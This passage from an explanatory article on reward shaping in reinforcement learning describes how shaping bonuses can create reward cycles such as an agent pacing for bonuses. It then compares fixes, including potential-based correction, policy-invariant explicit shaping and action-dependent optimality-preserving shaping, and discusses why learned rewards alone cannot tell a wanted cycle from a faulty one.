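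They demonstrated the failure on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a deliberately bad adviser gives a bonus of 1 for moves away from the goal. Even with heavy discounting (a factor of 0.3), stepping away from a square beside the goal and back forever earns bonuses worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, which is slightly more than the reward for finishing. Agents with the converted bonus did not learn the best policy, and more exploration early in training did not help. Agents that added Φₜ back when choosing actions did learn it.

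When the adviser instead encouraged moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that a positive bonus drives the potential Φ further below zero as training goes on. The agent then adds back a potential more negative than those that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the actions the adviser recommended. Even with accurate estimates, the advice would have no lasting effect, because Φₜ is negative and adding it removes exactly the value that the bonuses had added.

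Behboudian and colleagues also reproduced the original speed-ups on the large grid and in cart-pole, so the uncorrected method can help when the advice is good. It avoided the cycle on the grid, possibly because Φ falls first on the squares an agent visits often. While Φ is still settling, a move to a less visited square earns extra reward, which would keep the agent from staying in one place.

### Fading the advice out

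Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the task's reward alone. The agent learns the value Q of the task from the task's reward only, and learns Φ separately from the negated bonus as before. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where −Φ is the value of following the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the advice has no direct effect on the agent's choices, and ordinary learning can correct any bad habits that remain.

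On the small grid, agents found the best policy with both the good and the bad adviser. On the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, agents with good advice learned faster than agents without advice. The researchers chose C by trying several values, and the best value depended on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it was 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Someone choosing C may not know whether the advice is good, and a slow fade gives bad advice more time to do harm.

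Fading out the bonus protects the final policy but also removes the advice. That is acceptable when an agent only needs the advice to get started, but in some tasks it may keep needing the advice to reach any reward at all.

### Correcting the bonus one action at a time

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a bonus is harmless as long as the best actions stay best and the others stay worse, even if the total bonus differs between actions. For example, a bonus equal to the task's own reward doubles every return, so it leaves the best policy unchanged even though the total bonus depends heavily on what the agent does.

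Their method keeps separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. Let V_T and V_B be the values of the current policy under the task's reward and under the bonus, and let Q_T(s, a) be the task value of taking action a and then following that policy. If the agent receives a bonus F for the step, the method computes

gap = V_T(s) + V_B(s) − [Q_T(s, a) + F + γV_B(s′)]

The gap shows how much less the action is worth than the current policy when the task and the bonus both count. Two rules follow:

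- If the action is worse than the current policy for the task alone, the method lowers its bonus just enough to make the gap slightly positive.
- If the action is at least as good for the task alone, the method raises its bonus just enough to bring a positive gap down to zero.

In all other cases the bonus stays as it was.

In the corridor, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for each move right, the agent's current policy is to walk to the goal. From square 2, this policy is worth 10 for the task and 1 in bonuses. Stepping back to square 1 first is worth 9.80 for the task and 1.97 in later bonuses, a total of 11.77, so the original bonus makes stepping back the better choice. The method therefore sets the bonus for that step to just below −0.77. The lap between squares 2 and 1 still has a positive sum of about 0.23, but repeating it forever is now worth slightly less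 than the 11 for finishing. The method keeps as much of the bonus as it safely can, whereas a potential-based repair would have cancelled it to remove the lap's advantage.

If the agent already paces, the guarantee also depends on how it is trained. Pacing from square 2 is worth nothing for the task and about 49.7 in bonuses, while finishing is worth 11. Finishing is better for the task, so the method adds about 38.7 to the bonus for the last move. This makes the two options equal, so the agent could go on pacing. Forbes and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that training does not settle on an action if another action is no worse under the current policy and would be strictly better once the agent had switched to it. They consider this reasonable for any algorithm that explores enough. The proof also uses exact values, which the agent must estimate in practice.

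They tested the method on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents rarely find any points there without such a bonus, but the bonus can also attract them to needless risks. The comparison included several earlier methods:

- Potential-based intrinsic motivation gives bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step. To offset early bonuses after discounting, the final deduction can reach about 10¹⁹ in an episode of 4,500 steps. The agents stood still and never scored.
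- Generalised reward matching takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. The shortest delay, one step, worked best, but agents still scored significantly lower than with the plain bonus.
- Policy-invariant explicit shaping did well at first. Performance dropped as the bonus faded out towards the middle of training, and it never recovered.

All versions of the new method scored higher on average than the plain bonus and significantly higher than the earlier repairs. The researchers report a significant advantage over the plain bonus (p = 0.038) only for a version that phases in the corrections gradually while the value estimates improve. That comparison used 20 runs on a single game, so it is modest evidence that the repair improves on the plain bonus. There is clearer evidence that fading out a necessary bonus can hurt performance.

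### When the learned function is the only reward

Each of these repairs needs a separate task reward to protect, and a reward fitted to human judgements usually replaces it.

If the task's reward is zero, all three repairs work as designed but remove what the judges taught the agent. Every policy is then optimal for the task, so preserving the set of optimal policies means making the agent indifferent between them. With explicit shaping, the agent's task values are all zero, so it has no preference once the advice has faded. With the corrected conversion, adding Φₜ back cancels the whole value of the bonus. The method of Forbes and colleagues treats every action as good enough for the task and raises the less attractive ones until they tie with the current policy.

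Splitting the learned function into a gradient and a remainder requires no task reward, but the remainder contains all the information in the judgements about what the agent should do.

The remainder may even be the part of the reward that specifies the task. For example, a security robot that should patrol three rooms in a clockwise circle might have a learned reward of 1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each counterclockwise move. At every room, the rewards for moves out add up to zero, and so do the rewards for moves in, so the divergence is zero everywhere and the whole reward function is remainder. The judges want this reward cycle, and a repair that removed it would stop the patrol.

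Suppose the robot should instead carry a parcel to the next room clockwise and stop there. Judges who watch short clips might again prefer clockwise movement, and the fit could produce the same learned function. The cycle is now a fault, because a robot that keeps circling never delivers the parcel. Since the function is the same in both cases, you can't distinguish them by any calculation on it.

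The missing information has to come from outside the fitted steps. Marklund and Van Roy try to recover it from the comparisons themselves by fitting a judge's wants and expectations separately. A more direct way is to ask people whether a complete episode achieved its purpose and use their answers as the task reward. The learned bonus can then serve as advice, and the repairs have a task reward to preserve, though they would also preserve any mistakes in people's answers.
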